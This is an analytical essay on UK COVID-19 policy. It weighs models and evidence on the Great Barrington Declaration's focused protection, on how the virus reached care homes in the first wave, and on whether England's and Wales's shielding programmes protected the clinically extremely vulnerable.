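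The benefit depended on how many people counted as vulnerable. Protecting only the most vulnerable 2% gives a reduction of about 13% in the same calculation, because most severe disease then occurs outside the protected group. A government therefore gains little by shielding a small group, even thoroughly, but shielding a larger one means asking a fifth of the country, and the people who care for them, to live differently.

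Van Bunnik and colleagues wanted the general population to keep isolating cases, tracing contacts and distancing voluntarily rather than let the virus spread unchecked. They also wanted frequent tests for shielders. The second peak among the vulnerable could exceed the first if the reproduction number after lockdown went above about 2, or if adherence among the vulnerable fell below 74%. In every scenario, the vulnerable needed extra protection indefinitely. There was very little room to relax anything if the aim was to prevent any rise in cases. Van Bunnik and colleagues describe their work as an exploration of trade-offs, not a forecast.

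*Predictions of COVID-19 dynamics in the UK* considers a cruder policy based on age alone. The modellers simulated lifting restrictions on 7 May 2020 for everyone below a chosen age and keeping them for everyone else until the end of the year. Keeping everyone over 45 in lockdown gave the fewest deaths in 2020, but a large wave followed in 2021 when their restrictions ended. A cut-off of 65 gave the fewest deaths over the two years combined. With a cut-off of 60, the model projected about 138,000 deaths by the end of 2021.

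By that date the UK had actually recorded roughly 150,000 deaths within 28 days of a positive test. This is the most favourable comparison for focused protection from any of these models, and it counts strongly against the view that British suppression went well. But it does not show that focused protection would have achieved the modelled result. The real figure includes waves of more transmissible variants that nobody could have modelled in the spring of 2020, and in the model the over-60s stayed in lockdown for nearly eight months while the virus spread freely around them.

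England shielded people, but alongside general restrictions. In *The impact of shielding on COVID-19 hospitalisations and deaths during 2020*, Filipe, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to the health records of 24 million patients and to surveys of social contact. They then simulated the epidemic as if the shielded group, about 4% of the population, had met as many people as others of the same age. They estimate that shielding prevented about 2,800 deaths in that group by 1 December 2020, a reduction of 23%, and about 4,500 in the whole population outside care homes, a reduction of 13%.

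The survey used for these estimates identified shielders by whether they considered themselves at high risk, which only roughly matches the official list. The model's central estimate was about 27,000 total deaths, while the records implied about 41,000, although the model's wide range included the higher figure. An evaluation in Wales that directly compared shielded people with others found no clear effect on infections. If Filipe and colleagues are right, shielding was worth adding to suppression, but a reduction of a quarter is far less than vulnerable people would have needed in an unrestrained epidemic.

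### The case for the Declaration

The Great Barrington Declaration warned of real harms. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 3 October 2023* (2023), the inquiry's counsel listed lost education, worse mental health, untreated illness and a 10% fall in national output among the harms of the pandemic and the response to it. School closures take teaching from children who face little danger from the virus, and children whose parents cannot teach them at home or pay for help lose the most. A cancer that doctors find six months late may no longer be curable. Death counts that stop at the end of 2020 or 2021 leave out much of this harm.

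It is harder to say how much of the damage focused protection would have avoided. Patients stayed away from hospitals partly because they feared infection, and hospitals postponed operations partly because COVID-19 patients filled their beds. If demand for intensive care had reached ten times capacity, as in the Bath simulations, hospitals would have stopped more routine care. The case for focused protection is stronger for schools, because governments can choose to keep them open, though an epidemic of that size would also have sent many teachers home sick.

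Defenders of focused protection also argue that broad suppression failed by its own standard, because so many old people died while the whole country was under restrictions. Their best evidence is Britain's care homes. *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care* (Marsden, 2026) reports that the inquiry found no basis for the health secretary's claim to have put a "protective ring" around them. A government that had made protecting the vulnerable its main priority might have sent staff, tests and protective equipment to care homes sooner.

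Research from Scotland gives this argument some support. *Relation of severe COVID-19 in Scotland to transmission-related factors and risk conditions* links severe illness to recent time in hospital and to the number of adults in the household, both among people eligible for shielding and in the general population. Among people outside care homes, the share of severe cases attributable to hospital attendance peaked at 65% during the second wave. Better infection control in hospitals was therefore a form of focused protection that could have saved many lives without closing anything. It would also have been much easier with fewer infected patients and nurses entering hospitals.

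The Declaration said little about how to protect people outside care homes. Bhattacharya, Gupta and Kulldorff later proposed measures including temporary hotel rooms for older people who lived with younger relatives, home deliveries, more testing, and leave or safer duties for older workers. Bhattacharya later accepted that the most legitimate criticism of the plan was about how to carry it out.

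The difficulty is scale. England's shielding list had about 2.25 million names, and if 74% lived with others, about 1.7 million people would have needed somewhere else to stay or a household willing to isolate with them. Most people over 70 were not on that list. Some of these measures would have been worth attempting under any strategy, but under the Declaration they would have had to work almost immediately, because it called for everyone else to resume normal life at once. In the Bath model, an unrestrained epidemic doubled every 3.2 days, which would have left a government too little time to find accommodation for so many people.

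### What happened next

The value of delaying infections depended on vaccines. If none had worked, suppression would have postponed many infections but prevented few, while causing great harm. Hulme explains in *COVID-19* that he co-signed the Declaration partly because he expected any vaccine to come too late to prevent enormous harm to society. That was a reasonable worry in early October 2020, when results were not yet available from any of the large Western trials.

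The Memorandum was right about timing. Britain gave its first dose outside a trial on 8 December 2020, nine weeks after the Declaration. By the middle of February 2021 it had offered one to care home residents, everybody over 70 and the people on the shielding list. An older person who avoided the virus that autumn could therefore have some protection by the time they were exposed. Under focused protection, most infections would have come during those same months.

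Comparisons between countries are less conclusive. Sweden is the usual example, since it placed few restrictions on the general population while banning visits to care homes. Smith and colleagues note that care home residents still made up a high proportion of its deaths. Critics of focused protection point out that by the end of 2020, Sweden's death rate from COVID-19 was several times that of Norway or Finland. Defenders prefer to compare excess deaths from all causes over 2020 to 2022, and by that measure Sweden did better than much of Europe, including Britain.

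Both comparisons are accurate, but neither tests the Declaration. Swedes, a large share of whom live alone, cut their contacts voluntarily, and their government limited gatherings and moved older pupils to online lessons. The three-year count also includes a long period after Sweden had vaccinated most of its older people. Sweden is reasonable evidence that a country with high public trust can manage with lighter rules than Britain used. However, its neighbours' lower death toll in 2020 suggests that somewhat stricter rules would have saved lives before vaccines arrived.

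Comparing the UK's four nations removes some of these differences, because they had broadly the same health system and shared a vaccine supply. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reproduces the inquiry's account of the autumn of 2020. Advisers told Northern Ireland's ministers that they needed six weeks of restrictions. The ministers chose four weeks, starting on 16 October, then extended the restrictions by a week, let them lapse for a week and brought them back for two more. Cases rose by 25% in the week of the lapse. Scotland, which quickly imposed strict local measures, never reached the peaks seen elsewhere in the UK that autumn. Some of Northern Ireland's rise may have begun before the lapse, since infections take days to appear in the case figures, and Scotland differs from England in more than its rules. But one would expect this pattern if restrictions worked and delay did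 harm.

### What the inquiry concluded

The inquiry, chaired by retired judge Heather Hallett, published its findings on the overall strategy on 20 November 2025 in Hallett (2025), *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report*. According to NEN's *COVID verdict*, she found that failing to lock down in March 2020 would have led to an unacceptable loss of life, but that lockdowns became inevitable only because of what all four governments had done and failed to do. Dunton (2025), in *Covid Inquiry*, reports her conclusion that lockdowns "undoubtedly saved lives" and that the failure to act sooner could have led to more than 20,000 deaths.

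She was just as critical of the months around the Declaration. According to the BBC's summary of the report, the four governments paid too little attention to the prospect of a second wave, and Boris Johnson, then prime minister, hesitated over tougher restrictions while the virus spread, before another lockdown followed.

Hallett agreed with supporters of the Declaration that Britain should not have needed its lockdowns, but she proposed the opposite remedy, which was to act while infections are still low. Measures can then be milder and shorter, whereas a government that lets infections grow will probably have to choose between a lockdown and overwhelmed hospitals.

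Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said in a witness statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that neither his office nor SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, was ever convinced by focused protection. The Independent's *Anti-lockdown proposal in favour of herd immunity ‘flawed at multiple levels’* reports that he also called herd immunity "a clearly ridiculous goal of policy". Whitty was defending advice he had helped to give, so his evidence carries less weight than an outside assessment would, but the models mostly support his view.

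### Facts and values

Much of the dispute was about facts, and later evidence has resolved some of it. Vaccines came quickly, immunity to infection faded, new variants appeared, and many vulnerable people could not separate themselves from their households, all of which counts against the Great Barrington Declaration. It is still uncertain how much lasting harm came from closing schools and delaying treatment, and how much of that harm would have happened anyway. If the restrictions caused enough of it, particular ones could prove not to have been worthwhile, but this is unlikely to justify the Declaration's proposal to lift nearly all of them in October 2020.

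Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. Under perfect shielding, the Bath model gives almost 50,000 deaths in England among people at lower risk. Somebody has to judge whether open schools and ordinary social life justify those deaths, and whether a government may expose people to that risk when many of them would not have chosen it. A 30-year-old who dies usually loses more years of life than an 85-year-old, and people disagree about whether that should count. A year apart from grandchildren is also a larger loss to someone who may have only three years left.

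Both sides claimed to speak for the disadvantaged. The Declaration stressed that lockdowns fell hardest on the working class, many of whom could not work from home. But these people would often have been the first to catch the virus if restrictions had ended, and the least able to keep a vulnerable relative in a separate room. *Segmenting communities as public health strategy*, a social sciences and humanities response to the Edinburgh proposal, objects that dividing the population this way puts more of the restrictions and the burden on the people who are shielding.

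Governments that chose suppression still had to decide which activities to restrict. If a country can tolerate only so much transmission, opening restaurants leaves less room to open schools. In August 2020 the British government subsidised restaurant meals through the Eat Out to Help Out scheme, which the inquiry found ministers had devised without scientific advice. A government that shared the Declaration's concern for children could have kept restaurants quieter that summer and had more room to keep schools open in the winter.

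## Why did the shielding of care homes fail in the first COVID-19 wave?

Supporters and opponents of the Great Barrington Declaration agreed that care homes needed special protection. In the spring of 2020 the virus killed residents in very large numbers, even though care homes ought to be among the easier places to shield, because residents live at known addresses, few of them go out, and managers control who enters. About 410,000 people live in English care homes. They make up less than 1% of the population but accounted for an estimated 30% or more of England's COVID-19 deaths in 2020 (Flannagan, Chudasama and colleagues, 2023, *Attribution of nosocomial seeding to long-term care facility COVID-19 outbreaks*). In France, a national survey recorded about 12,500 deaths among residents by 7 May, just under half of the country's total. The share was also close to half in Scotland and Sweden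 that spring, and across countries it ranged from 19% to 72% (*Risk Factors Associated with Nursing Home COVID-19 Outbreaks*).

Some of that range comes from how countries counted deaths. Scotland's figure covers deaths inside care homes, while the English and French figures include residents who died in hospital. The French survey also included people diagnosed by doctors without a positive test. In England, tests were in short supply, so many COVID-19 deaths were not recorded as such. *Consensus statement on the association between the discharge of patients from hospitals* (Guthrie, Comas-Herrera and colleagues, 2022), a review by government scientific advisers, cites an estimate of 29,542 excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in a normal year) in English care homes between 4 March and 7 August 2020. The official COVID-19 count may have missed up to 10,000 residents killed by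 the virus.

Paton (2026), in *The Covid Inquiry has a care home blindspot*, points out that deaths certified as due to other causes also peaked that April and May, and calls for more attention to the wider effects of government policy. Undiagnosed COVID-19 is the likelier explanation for these deaths, because almost all the excess deaths were in the 27% of homes that had at least one recorded COVID-19 death. If cancelled doctors' visits or loneliness had caused most of them, the other homes should have had many excess deaths too. However, an outbreak that leaves a home short of staff can also kill residents who never catch the virus.

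Most homes had no recorded COVID-19 deaths in the first wave. In Wales, 31% of homes had a detected outbreak, and the proportion in Scotland was similar.

### Patients discharged from hospital

In March 2020, English hospitals began clearing beds for an expected surge of COVID-19 patients. They discharged about 25,000 people into care homes between 17 March and 15 April. Hospitals had tested some of these people, although The MJ's *Care homes were an 'afterthought' during pandemic, watchdog warns* describes them all as untested. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, said nobody could know how many were infected, because the policy was to test only people with symptoms.

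Flannagan and colleagues estimated how many outbreaks in English care homes may have been started by a hospital discharge. They matched the addresses of people who had tested positive to care homes, then used hospital records to find residents who had probably caught the virus in hospital. They counted an outbreak if its first known case was such a resident. Between March 2020 and June 2021, 431 of 15,797 outbreaks (2.7%) met this definition, and these accounted for 3.6% of residents' deaths. A looser definition of hospital infection raised the figures to 6.6% and 8.8%.

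This method is weak for the first wave. Only 1.3% of outbreaks met the main definition before regular testing of residents began on 6 July 2020, compared with 3.4% afterwards. The 1.3% is probably too low, because a patient who left hospital in March without symptoms or a test could start an outbreak and never appear in the data.

Public Health Scotland avoided this problem by counting every discharge, tested or not. Guthrie and colleagues describe how its analysts compared the risk of an outbreak starting 7 to 21 days after a discharge with the risk at other times. The raw risk was 2.85 times as high. After they adjusted for the home's size and other characteristics, it was 1.18 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.52). A Welsh analysis using the same method gave 1.15. Large homes take more patients from hospital, but more other people also enter them, which explains most of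 the raw difference.

Neither adjusted result was statistically significant, but the effect may not have been zero. If the ratio of 1.18 is right and reflects cause and effect, discharges caused about 15% of the outbreaks that began in those two-week windows. At the upper end of the interval, they would have caused about a third. The adjusted ratio was 1.27 after the discharge of an untested patient and 0.95 after the discharge of a patient who had tested negative. A few untested patients carrying the virus in would produce this pattern, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure.

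Researchers at Swansea University instead estimated how much faster Welsh outbreaks grew after a discharge. The effect was small, and could mean that about 1.8% of discharged patients were infected. At that rate, about 450 of the 25,000 patients discharged in England would have been infected. Even if each had started a separate outbreak, they would account for less than a tenth of the 5,265 outbreaks that Flannagan and colleagues identified in England before 6 July. To explain half of those outbreaks, more than 10% of the patients would have had to be infected, and each would have had to infect a different home. The share of discharged patients who were infected may well have been higher in England than in Wales, and discharges outside those four weeks would add to the total, but discharge is unlikely to have been the main way the virus entered care homes.

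### Staff, visitors and infection without symptoms

Staff entered care homes far more often than patients arriving from hospital did. The 843 Scottish homes that took anyone from hospital between March and May 2020 received an average of six people each. Over the same three months, a typical home would have had many hundreds of staff-days of contact with residents.

The Vivaldi survey of managers at more than 5,000 English homes, carried out in May and June 2020, gave the best early evidence on how staffing mattered. Residents' odds of infection were about a fifth lower in homes that gave staff sick pay. Infection was more common where managers relied heavily on agency workers, or where staff often worked at other sites. A care worker who loses a day's wages by staying at home may come in with a mild cough, and one who works in three homes can carry an infection between them. But homes that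 offer sick pay may also be better funded and better run, and a survey can only partly adjust for these differences.

Vivaldi also gives some support to the discharge explanation. For each additional admission, the odds of an outbreak were 8% higher, which compounds to nearly 60% over six admissions, the Scottish average. However, the survey did not record which came first. A home with an outbreak sends more residents to hospital and later takes many of them back, so outbreaks could have caused some of the admissions. Admissions were not associated with large outbreaks (those that infected more than a third of residents and staff or more than 20 people).

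In a survey of 74 homes in the French Alps, *Outbreaks of COVID-19 in Nursing Homes* found that infection among staff was the only factor associated with an outbreak among residents (odds ratio 11.2, with a very wide interval of 2.3 to 53.6). Here too, the order of infection is unclear, because staff and residents can infect each other and a count of cases in each group does not show which was infected first.

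Better records of staff movements would have helped. Disabled Peoples Organisations (2025), in a submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, point out that England had no central record of how many care workers came from agencies or moved between hospitals, homes and other workplaces. Officials could roughly count the patients leaving hospital, but they had little information about the staff, who entered care homes most often. That may be one reason the public argument focused on hospital discharges.

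Relatives and friends probably played a smaller part in bringing the virus into care homes once visiting bans began. France stopped visits on 10 March, and few people visited British homes after late March. Visitors could have brought the virus in before then, when nobody was testing for it, but we have no good way to measure how often they did. Doctors, district nurses and ambulance crews kept coming throughout, and some of them visited several homes.

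Any of these people could bring the virus in without knowing it. When investigators tested everyone in four London homes with outbreaks in early April 2020, half of the infected residents and a third of the infected staff had no symptoms before the test or in the fortnight after it. Temperature checks at the door would have missed them. Usually, only the first few residents with symptoms were tested, which was enough to confirm an outbreak but not to find everyone who was spreading the virus. In terms of the breach-rate model, homes had frequent contact with the outside and were slow to detect breaches.

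### What genome studies add

The virus mutates as it spreads, so researchers can compare its genomes from different people to see which infections are closely related. A study of about 700 care home residents in the East of England found that only 5.8% had definitely caught the virus in hospital. Care homes had a similar variety of lineages to the surrounding community, as one would expect if the virus had entered many times through ordinary contact. In Norfolk and Suffolk, six care facilities shared a lineage that researchers did not find in the community or in hospital patients. Only two of the 89 cases definitely came from hospital. Shared staff or visiting professionals probably carried the virus between the buildings.

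These percentages can mislead because they count cases, not introductions. If one patient returns infected and starts an outbreak of 40 cases, that patient accounts for only 2.5% of them. The mix of lineages is better evidence against discharge as the main route, because if discharged patients had started most outbreaks, the strains in care homes should resemble those circulating in hospitals.

Studies disagree about how many times the virus entered each home. The London outbreaks involved several introductions per home, while an international review concluded that most outbreaks came from a single introduction. The virus mutates too slowly for genetic sequencing to show who infected whom. If a cleaner and a resident have identical viruses, investigators need dates and rotas to work out who had it first.

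### Community infection and the size of the home

Several studies suggest that infection in the surrounding community was the main influence on care home outbreaks. In Northern Ireland, the weekly number of outbreaks followed COVID-19 admissions to hospital, a rough guide to community infection, more closely than it followed discharges to care homes. American studies of nursing homes in 2020 found that a home's size and the infection rate in its county predicted outbreaks better than its federal quality rating. Good care did not keep the virus out if many staff lived where it was spreading. Some of the American studies also found smaller outbreaks in homes with more nursing staff, which supports Paton's view that staffing matters, though mostly after the virus has entered.

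Larger homes were much more likely to have outbreaks in the British data. A Scottish home with 90 or more beds was about 17 times as likely to have one as a home with fewer than 20. Guthrie and colleagues treat size as a proxy for the total number of people entering a home, and cite its effect as their main reason for thinking that hospital discharge was not the dominant route of infection.

That argument is weaker than the conclusion it supports. A home with 100 residents has about seven times as many people who could become the first case as a home with 15, so much of the effect of size would appear however the virus got in. The comparison is also uneven, because the effect of size is measured between the largest and smallest homes, while the effect of discharge is measured between two weeks and other weeks. Stronger evidence is that discharges were rare compared with staff shifts, and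 that two national analyses found little extra risk after discharges. Discharge probably started a minority of first-wave outbreaks, and staff probably brought in most of the rest. The case for staff rests partly on ruling out other routes, because nobody recorded staff infections well enough to trace them directly.

### Homes that closed their doors

In the spring of 2020, staff in some French nursing homes moved in with the residents. *Coronavirus Disease 2019 Outcomes in French Nursing Homes That Implemented Staff Confinement* (Belmin, Um-Din and colleagues, 2020) covers 17 homes where staff did this for at least a week, found mostly through news reports. It compares infections in these homes with those in a national survey of 9,513 facilities. On average, 33 of a home's 47 staff took part. They slept on camp beds in offices and dining rooms, usually for two or three weeks, and the homes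 admitted no new residents during that time.

| Confirmed and possible COVID-19 | Homes with live-in staff | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| Homes with an infected resident | 5.9% | 48.3% |
| Residents infected | 0.4% | 9.0% |
| Residents who died | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Staff infected | 1.5% | 7.6% |

All five infected residents lived in the same home, and all five died. The first had fallen ill before the staff moved in, and the other four lived in the same unit. At the national rate, about eight of the 17 homes would have had an infected resident, so chance is unlikely to explain why only one did. Size doesn't explain it either, since homes in both groups averaged about 73 residents. Thirteen of the 17 homes had also run short of protective equipment.

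Selection is a bigger problem. Staff have much less reason to lock themselves in once their home has an outbreak, so this group was bound to contain few homes that the virus had reached early. Eight of the homes were in regions where the virus infected less than 3% of nursing home residents. Staff willing to sleep at work for a fortnight are probably also unusually careful about washing their hands.

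Of the 12 staff in these homes with confirmed or possible infections, only one had moved in. The other 11 were among the roughly 240 who had not, a rate of almost 5%. The virus was therefore circulating among people who would otherwise have been coming to work, although some of them may have chosen not to move in because they already felt ill. The true benefit of staff moving in is probably smaller than the table suggests but still large.

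The homes could not keep this up. Five began a second period with fresh staff, while six of the others stopped mainly because they had too few volunteers. Belmin and colleagues accept that labour law and the strain on families rule it out as a general model. Luck mattered too, because only three homes tested staff before the first period. One of them found three volunteers who were infected without symptoms and would otherwise have lived with the residents.

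Hong Kong relied instead on preparations it had made after SARS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus, killed care home residents there in 2003. Homes had to appoint an infection control officer, and they stocked protective equipment and practised for outbreaks. In 2020, hospitals admitted every confirmed case, however mild, and close contacts went to separate quarantine centres, so care home staff did not have to isolate infected residents in crowded buildings. By mid-May 2020, no resident had died of COVID-19. But Hong Kong had recorded only about 1,000 cases among 7.5 million people by then, so few care workers would have been infected, and its homes had not yet faced the same risk of infection from outside as British homes.

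Closing a home also harms the people inside it. Relatives often help residents to eat and drink, and they may be the first to notice that someone with dementia is in pain. *Impact of the first COVID-19 epidemic wave in a large French network* cites evidence that visiting bans damaged residents' mental health and cognition. According to Marsden, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry called the harm from visiting restrictions "immense". Visitors were probably a minor route of infection once the epidemic was under way, so a home could have admitted one relative, under the same precautions as staff, at a modest extra risk. A few of the French homes allowed families to visit dying residents even while staff were living on site.

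### The court and the inquiry

Cathy Gardner and Fay Harris, whose fathers had died in care homes, took the British government to court over its discharge policy. In April 2022 the High Court ruled that the policy in March and early April 2020 had been unlawful in one respect. Ministers had not properly weighed the risk of asymptomatic transmission, and so had failed to advise homes to keep newly admitted patients without symptoms apart from other residents for up to 14 days where practicable. The judges did not condemn the decision to free hospital beds, and they rejected the human rights claims.

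A month later the government published the review by Guthrie and colleagues, which concluded that discharge was not the main route. This does not conflict with the ruling, because an unlawful policy can account for only a small share of deaths. One of the advisers was an expert witness for the bereaved families in the case, another had given statements for the government, and several had co-written the studies under review.

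Yates (2026), one of the Bath modellers, summarises the findings on discharge from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on the care sector, published on 20 October 2026. The inquiry accepted that hospitals needed the beds. But England, Wales and Northern Ireland did not at first advise isolation for everyone discharged to care homes, which the inquiry called a "significant omission". It found that the evidence justified this precaution by mid-March 2020, and Scotland introduced it earlier than the other three nations. Governments did not know which homes could isolate people safely, and had no alternative places ready. A 2016 pandemic exercise had identified the need to plan for this, but officials had not finished the work. Some care home managers felt unable to refuse patients.

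Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the inquiry in 2025 that moving patients from hospitals to care homes was the least bad choice. Newswav's *Hancock* reports his evidence that it was a government decision "driven" by Simon Stevens, then head of the NHS in England. If hospitals had been about to overflow, keeping thousands of people who were medically fit to leave could also have caused deaths. That is a fair defence of discharging patients quickly, but it does not explain why homes received no advice to isolate them, since isolating them there would not have used any hospital beds.

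The inquiry also criticised the slow response beyond discharge. Dementia Community's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry publishes report on the care sector (Module 6)* quotes Hallett as saying that homes "received insufficient protection at the time they most needed it". England's social care action plan, which promised tests for every care worker who needed one, came out on 15 April. East Devon Watch's *Covid* (2021) notes that care home deaths were then peaking at about 400 a day. People usually die weeks after infection, so many of those residents had caught the virus in March, when a policy for staff could still have helped them.

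The report makes eight recommendations. They include better emergency preparation, guidance on visiting and mandatory training in end-of-life care, according to EconoTimes' *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Finds Care Home Failures as Families Describe Anger* (2026).

### What changed in later waves

English homes began regular testing in July 2020, weekly for staff and monthly for residents. In December they added rapid tests for staff twice a week, according to *Changes in COVID-19 outbreak severity and duration in long-term care facilities*. With weekly tests, a worker who becomes infectious at a random time waits an average of three and a half days for the next test, plus the time the laboratory takes. Testing twice a week cuts the average wait to less than two days. Paton argues that evaluations have found little evidence that testing people without symptoms prevented outbreaks. Testing should at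 least have helped managers notice outbreaks sooner, but rapid tests miss some infections and cannot help if staff skip them.

Protective equipment became much easier to get after the first wave. From May 2020 the government also paid for measures to limit staff movement between homes and to maintain the wages of workers who had to isolate. These changes addressed weaknesses that Vivaldi had identified, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many lives each saved. Homes adopted them at about the time testing increased. Guthrie and colleagues also note that no one could systematically monitor how staff used protective equipment in the first wave.

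These measures together were not enough when infection rose again. Flannagan and colleagues identified 10,532 outbreaks in English care homes between July 2020 and June 2021, twice as many as before. More testing explains part of the increase, but many residents still died that winter.

Vaccination made the clearest difference. By mid-February 2021, more than 90% of care home residents in England had received at least one dose. *COVID-19 outbreaks in care homes* cites the later Vivaldi study, which followed staff and residents over time. In that study, two doses were 61.7% effective against infection and 96.4% against death during the first year. The virus could still enter a home, but it was far less likely to kill the people it infected. Protection against infection faded and fell further when Omicron arrived, while protection against severe illness largely held.

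Hong Kong's care homes had drills and equipment that had seemed very effective in 2020, but most of their residents were still unvaccinated when Omicron spread through the city in early 2022. The virus reached most homes within weeks and killed thousands of residents.

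## Did the United Kingdom's shielding programme protect the people on its list?

Most people at high risk from COVID-19 lived in their own homes, where no manager controlled who came in. On 22 March 2020, the day before the first lockdown, the British government told people in England to stay indoors for 12 weeks if it thought they were among the most likely to die from the virus. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland ran similar programmes. Ireland was the only other country to try anything like it.

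### Building the list

The UK's four chief medical officers agreed the qualifying conditions on 18 March, including organ transplants, certain cancers, severe lung disease and treatments that suppress the immune system. Officials called people with these conditions clinically extremely vulnerable, but had no quick way to find them. According to the National Audit Office's *Protecting and supporting the clinically extremely vulnerable during lockdown* (2021), a pandemic exercise in 2016 had not tested plans for shielding. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's data systems, produced a first list of about 870,000 people in two days, using hospital records that were seven weeks out of date.

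GP records brought the shielding list to 1.3 million people by 12 April. Doctors then reviewed their own patients, and the list reached 2.2 million by 7 May. Between mid-April and mid-May it grew by 15% in one local authority and 352% in another. Differences in health are unlikely to explain such a wide range.

About 40% of the people on the list joined it after 12 April. Deaths from COVID-19 among clinically extremely vulnerable people had peaked on 9 April. People who died that day had typically caught the virus about three weeks earlier, before the programme began. Some people had started to isolate without waiting for a letter, but the programme came too late to prevent many of the deaths in the first wave.

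Officials also added 126,000 people to the list by mistake because hospital records were vague, while others who should have been on it received no advice. CVF (2024), a group representing clinically vulnerable families, quotes Scottish GPs who complained in May 2020 that they lacked robust evidence about who was at risk.

Even an accurate list would have left out most of the people who died. Jani and colleagues studied 1.3 million people around Glasgow between March and May 2020. About 2% were on the shielding list, and another 27% were not on it but had some risk factor, such as age or a common illness. In *Emergency Prehospital Care and Shielding*, their expert report to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Snooks, Porter and Kingston (2024) state that people on the list in this study were roughly 50 times as likely to die from COVID-19 as people at low risk, and the middle group about 25 times as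 likely. Combining these ratios with the sizes of the groups suggests that about one in eight of the people who died was on the list and about four in five were in the middle group.

In February 2021 the government tried to find more of these people with QCovid, a risk calculator developed by an Oxford-led team. It uses age, sex, ethnicity, body mass index, local deprivation and medical history to predict the risk of hospital admission or death. When the team tested it on patients whose records they had not used to build it, the 5% with the highest predicted risk of death included about three-quarters of those who died from COVID-19. Where a record lacked someone's weight or ethnicity, officials assumed a high-risk value, so they also selected some people at ordinary risk.

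The QCovid risk model identified up to 1.7 million more people in England for shielding, but only after the second wave had peaked. The main benefit was therefore that about 820,000 of them moved up the queue for a vaccine.

### Letters and food boxes

The letters told people not to go out for shopping, leisure or travel, and to keep apart even from relatives in the same house. People who registered could get food, medicine and help with basic care. A call centre tried to reach 1.8 million people who had not registered, but failed to register 815,000 of them. For about 375,000, the NHS had a wrong phone number or none at all. The other 440,000 declined, and some hung up because they thought it was a nuisance call.

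The first food boxes arrived five days after shielding began. By 1 August suppliers had delivered 4.7 million boxes to about 510,000 people, at roughly £43 a box. Around four in five recipients were satisfied with the contents. Local councils were much less satisfied with the emergency supplies they received to distribute in the first fortnight, which included catering-size containers that were no use to someone living alone. *Funding will be key to any future shielding programme, Covid Inquiry finds* (Colquhoun, 2026) cites an estimate of about 400,000 medicine deliveries in England in the first month. The NHS counted the deliveries that pharmacies claimed for, but could not tell whether people got their medicines when they needed them.

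The programme in England cost £308 million up to 1 August 2020, when the government paused it. Two-thirds of that went on food. New advice for the lockdowns of November 2020 and January 2021 allowed people to go out for exercise. The government stopped advising people to shield at the end of March 2021 and formally closed the programme that September.

### The Welsh evaluation

The most thorough evaluation is EVITE Immunity, led from Swansea University, which linked health records for almost everyone in Wales. In its first phase, Snooks, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Did the UK's public health shielding policy protect the clinically extremely vulnerable*, compared 117,415 shielded people with the remaining 3.1 million. Over a year, 5.9% of the shielded group and 5.7% of everyone else had a recorded infection. (A later corrigendum added an author whom the team had left out, and did not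 change the data.)

Shielded people had more tests, so doctors probably found more of their mild infections. If no untested people were infected, the shielded and comparison groups had almost the same infection rate. If untested people were infected as often as tested people of the same age and sex, the rate was about 16% in the shielded group and 19% in the comparison group. Snooks and colleagues considered neither assumption credible, so the true difference probably lies between these two estimates.

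The general population was also much younger and healthier than the shielded group. For the second phase, Snooks, Akbari and colleagues (2025) matched shielded people with others of the same sex, similar age and similar use of hospital services in the previous year (*Evaluation of the UK's COVID-19 public health policy "Shielding"*).

| Over one year | Shielded (123,293 people) | Matched (120,997 people) |
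|---|---|---|
| Had a COVID-19 test | 38.6% | 32.9% |
| Tested positive | 6.1% | 6.2% |
| Suspected hospital-acquired infection | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Died with COVID-19 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Died from any cause | 7.0% | 3.5% |

After adjustment for age, sex and local deprivation, the odds of a positive test were 3% lower in the shielded group (95% confidence interval 6% lower to 0.4% higher). Snooks and colleagues reported no evidence that shielding reduced infections or deaths from COVID-19. That is a fair description of the results, but they do not show that shielding had no effect.

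The shielded group was less healthy than the matched group even after matching on hospital visits, so its higher death rate does not mean that shielding killed people. On a frailty index, 42% of the shielded group counted as fit, compared with 58% of the matched group. The two groups had almost the same rate of recorded infection, so the difference in COVID-19 deaths came from what happened after infection. There were about 18 COVID-19 deaths for every 100 shielded people who tested positive, compared with between 12 and 13 for every 100 in the matched group.

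The deaths are at most weak evidence that shielding worked. Shielded people were 2.2 times as likely as the matched group to die from causes other than COVID-19, but only 1.4 times as likely to die from COVID-19. If the virus had increased everyone's existing risk of death in proportion, the two ratios would have been equal, so the lower one suggests a 38% reduction in COVID-19 deaths. However, much of the gap comes from cancer patients, who often die of cancer whether or not they are protected from the virus. Without them, the apparent reduction falls to about 21%, and other illnesses could account for some of that too.

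Hospital infections also affect the comparison. Excluding suspected hospital-acquired infections, 5.0% of shielded people and 5.6% of the matched group had a recorded infection. This suggests shielded people were about 10% less likely to catch the virus elsewhere, even though they were tested more often. Two of the four clinical subgroups also had lower odds of a positive test overall, by 7% for people with severe respiratory conditions and 9% for those on immunosuppressive treatment. But the odds were 9% higher in a mixed group of other conditions, so the subgroup results are hardly decisive.

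The timing of the study may have made the programme look more effective than it was. The researchers followed the matched group from 23 March 2020, but followed shielded people for a year from the date they joined the list. For someone who joined in May, the study therefore left out the worst of the first wave and included some weeks with few infections in the spring of 2021. Early vaccination would also have helped the shielded group in the last weeks of the study.

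### A fair counterfactual

The matched group was living under lockdown too. In a questionnaire sent in February 2022, 86% of matched respondents said they had strictly avoided contact at the start of the pandemic, compared with 91% of shielded respondents. But about 60% of shielded respondents said they had never gone out for shopping, leisure or travel, compared with 28% of matched respondents. Only a third of the people who got the questionnaire replied, and they had to remember what they had done almost two years earlier.

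The comparison therefore tests what shielding added to a lockdown. A fair counterfactual would be the same people under the same national rules, but without the letter or the support that came with it. The government could have approximated this by sending letters to some areas a few weeks before others, in random order. That would have been hard to defend in March 2020, when ministers believed the letters would save lives, but staggering later changes to the advice would have been easier to defend.

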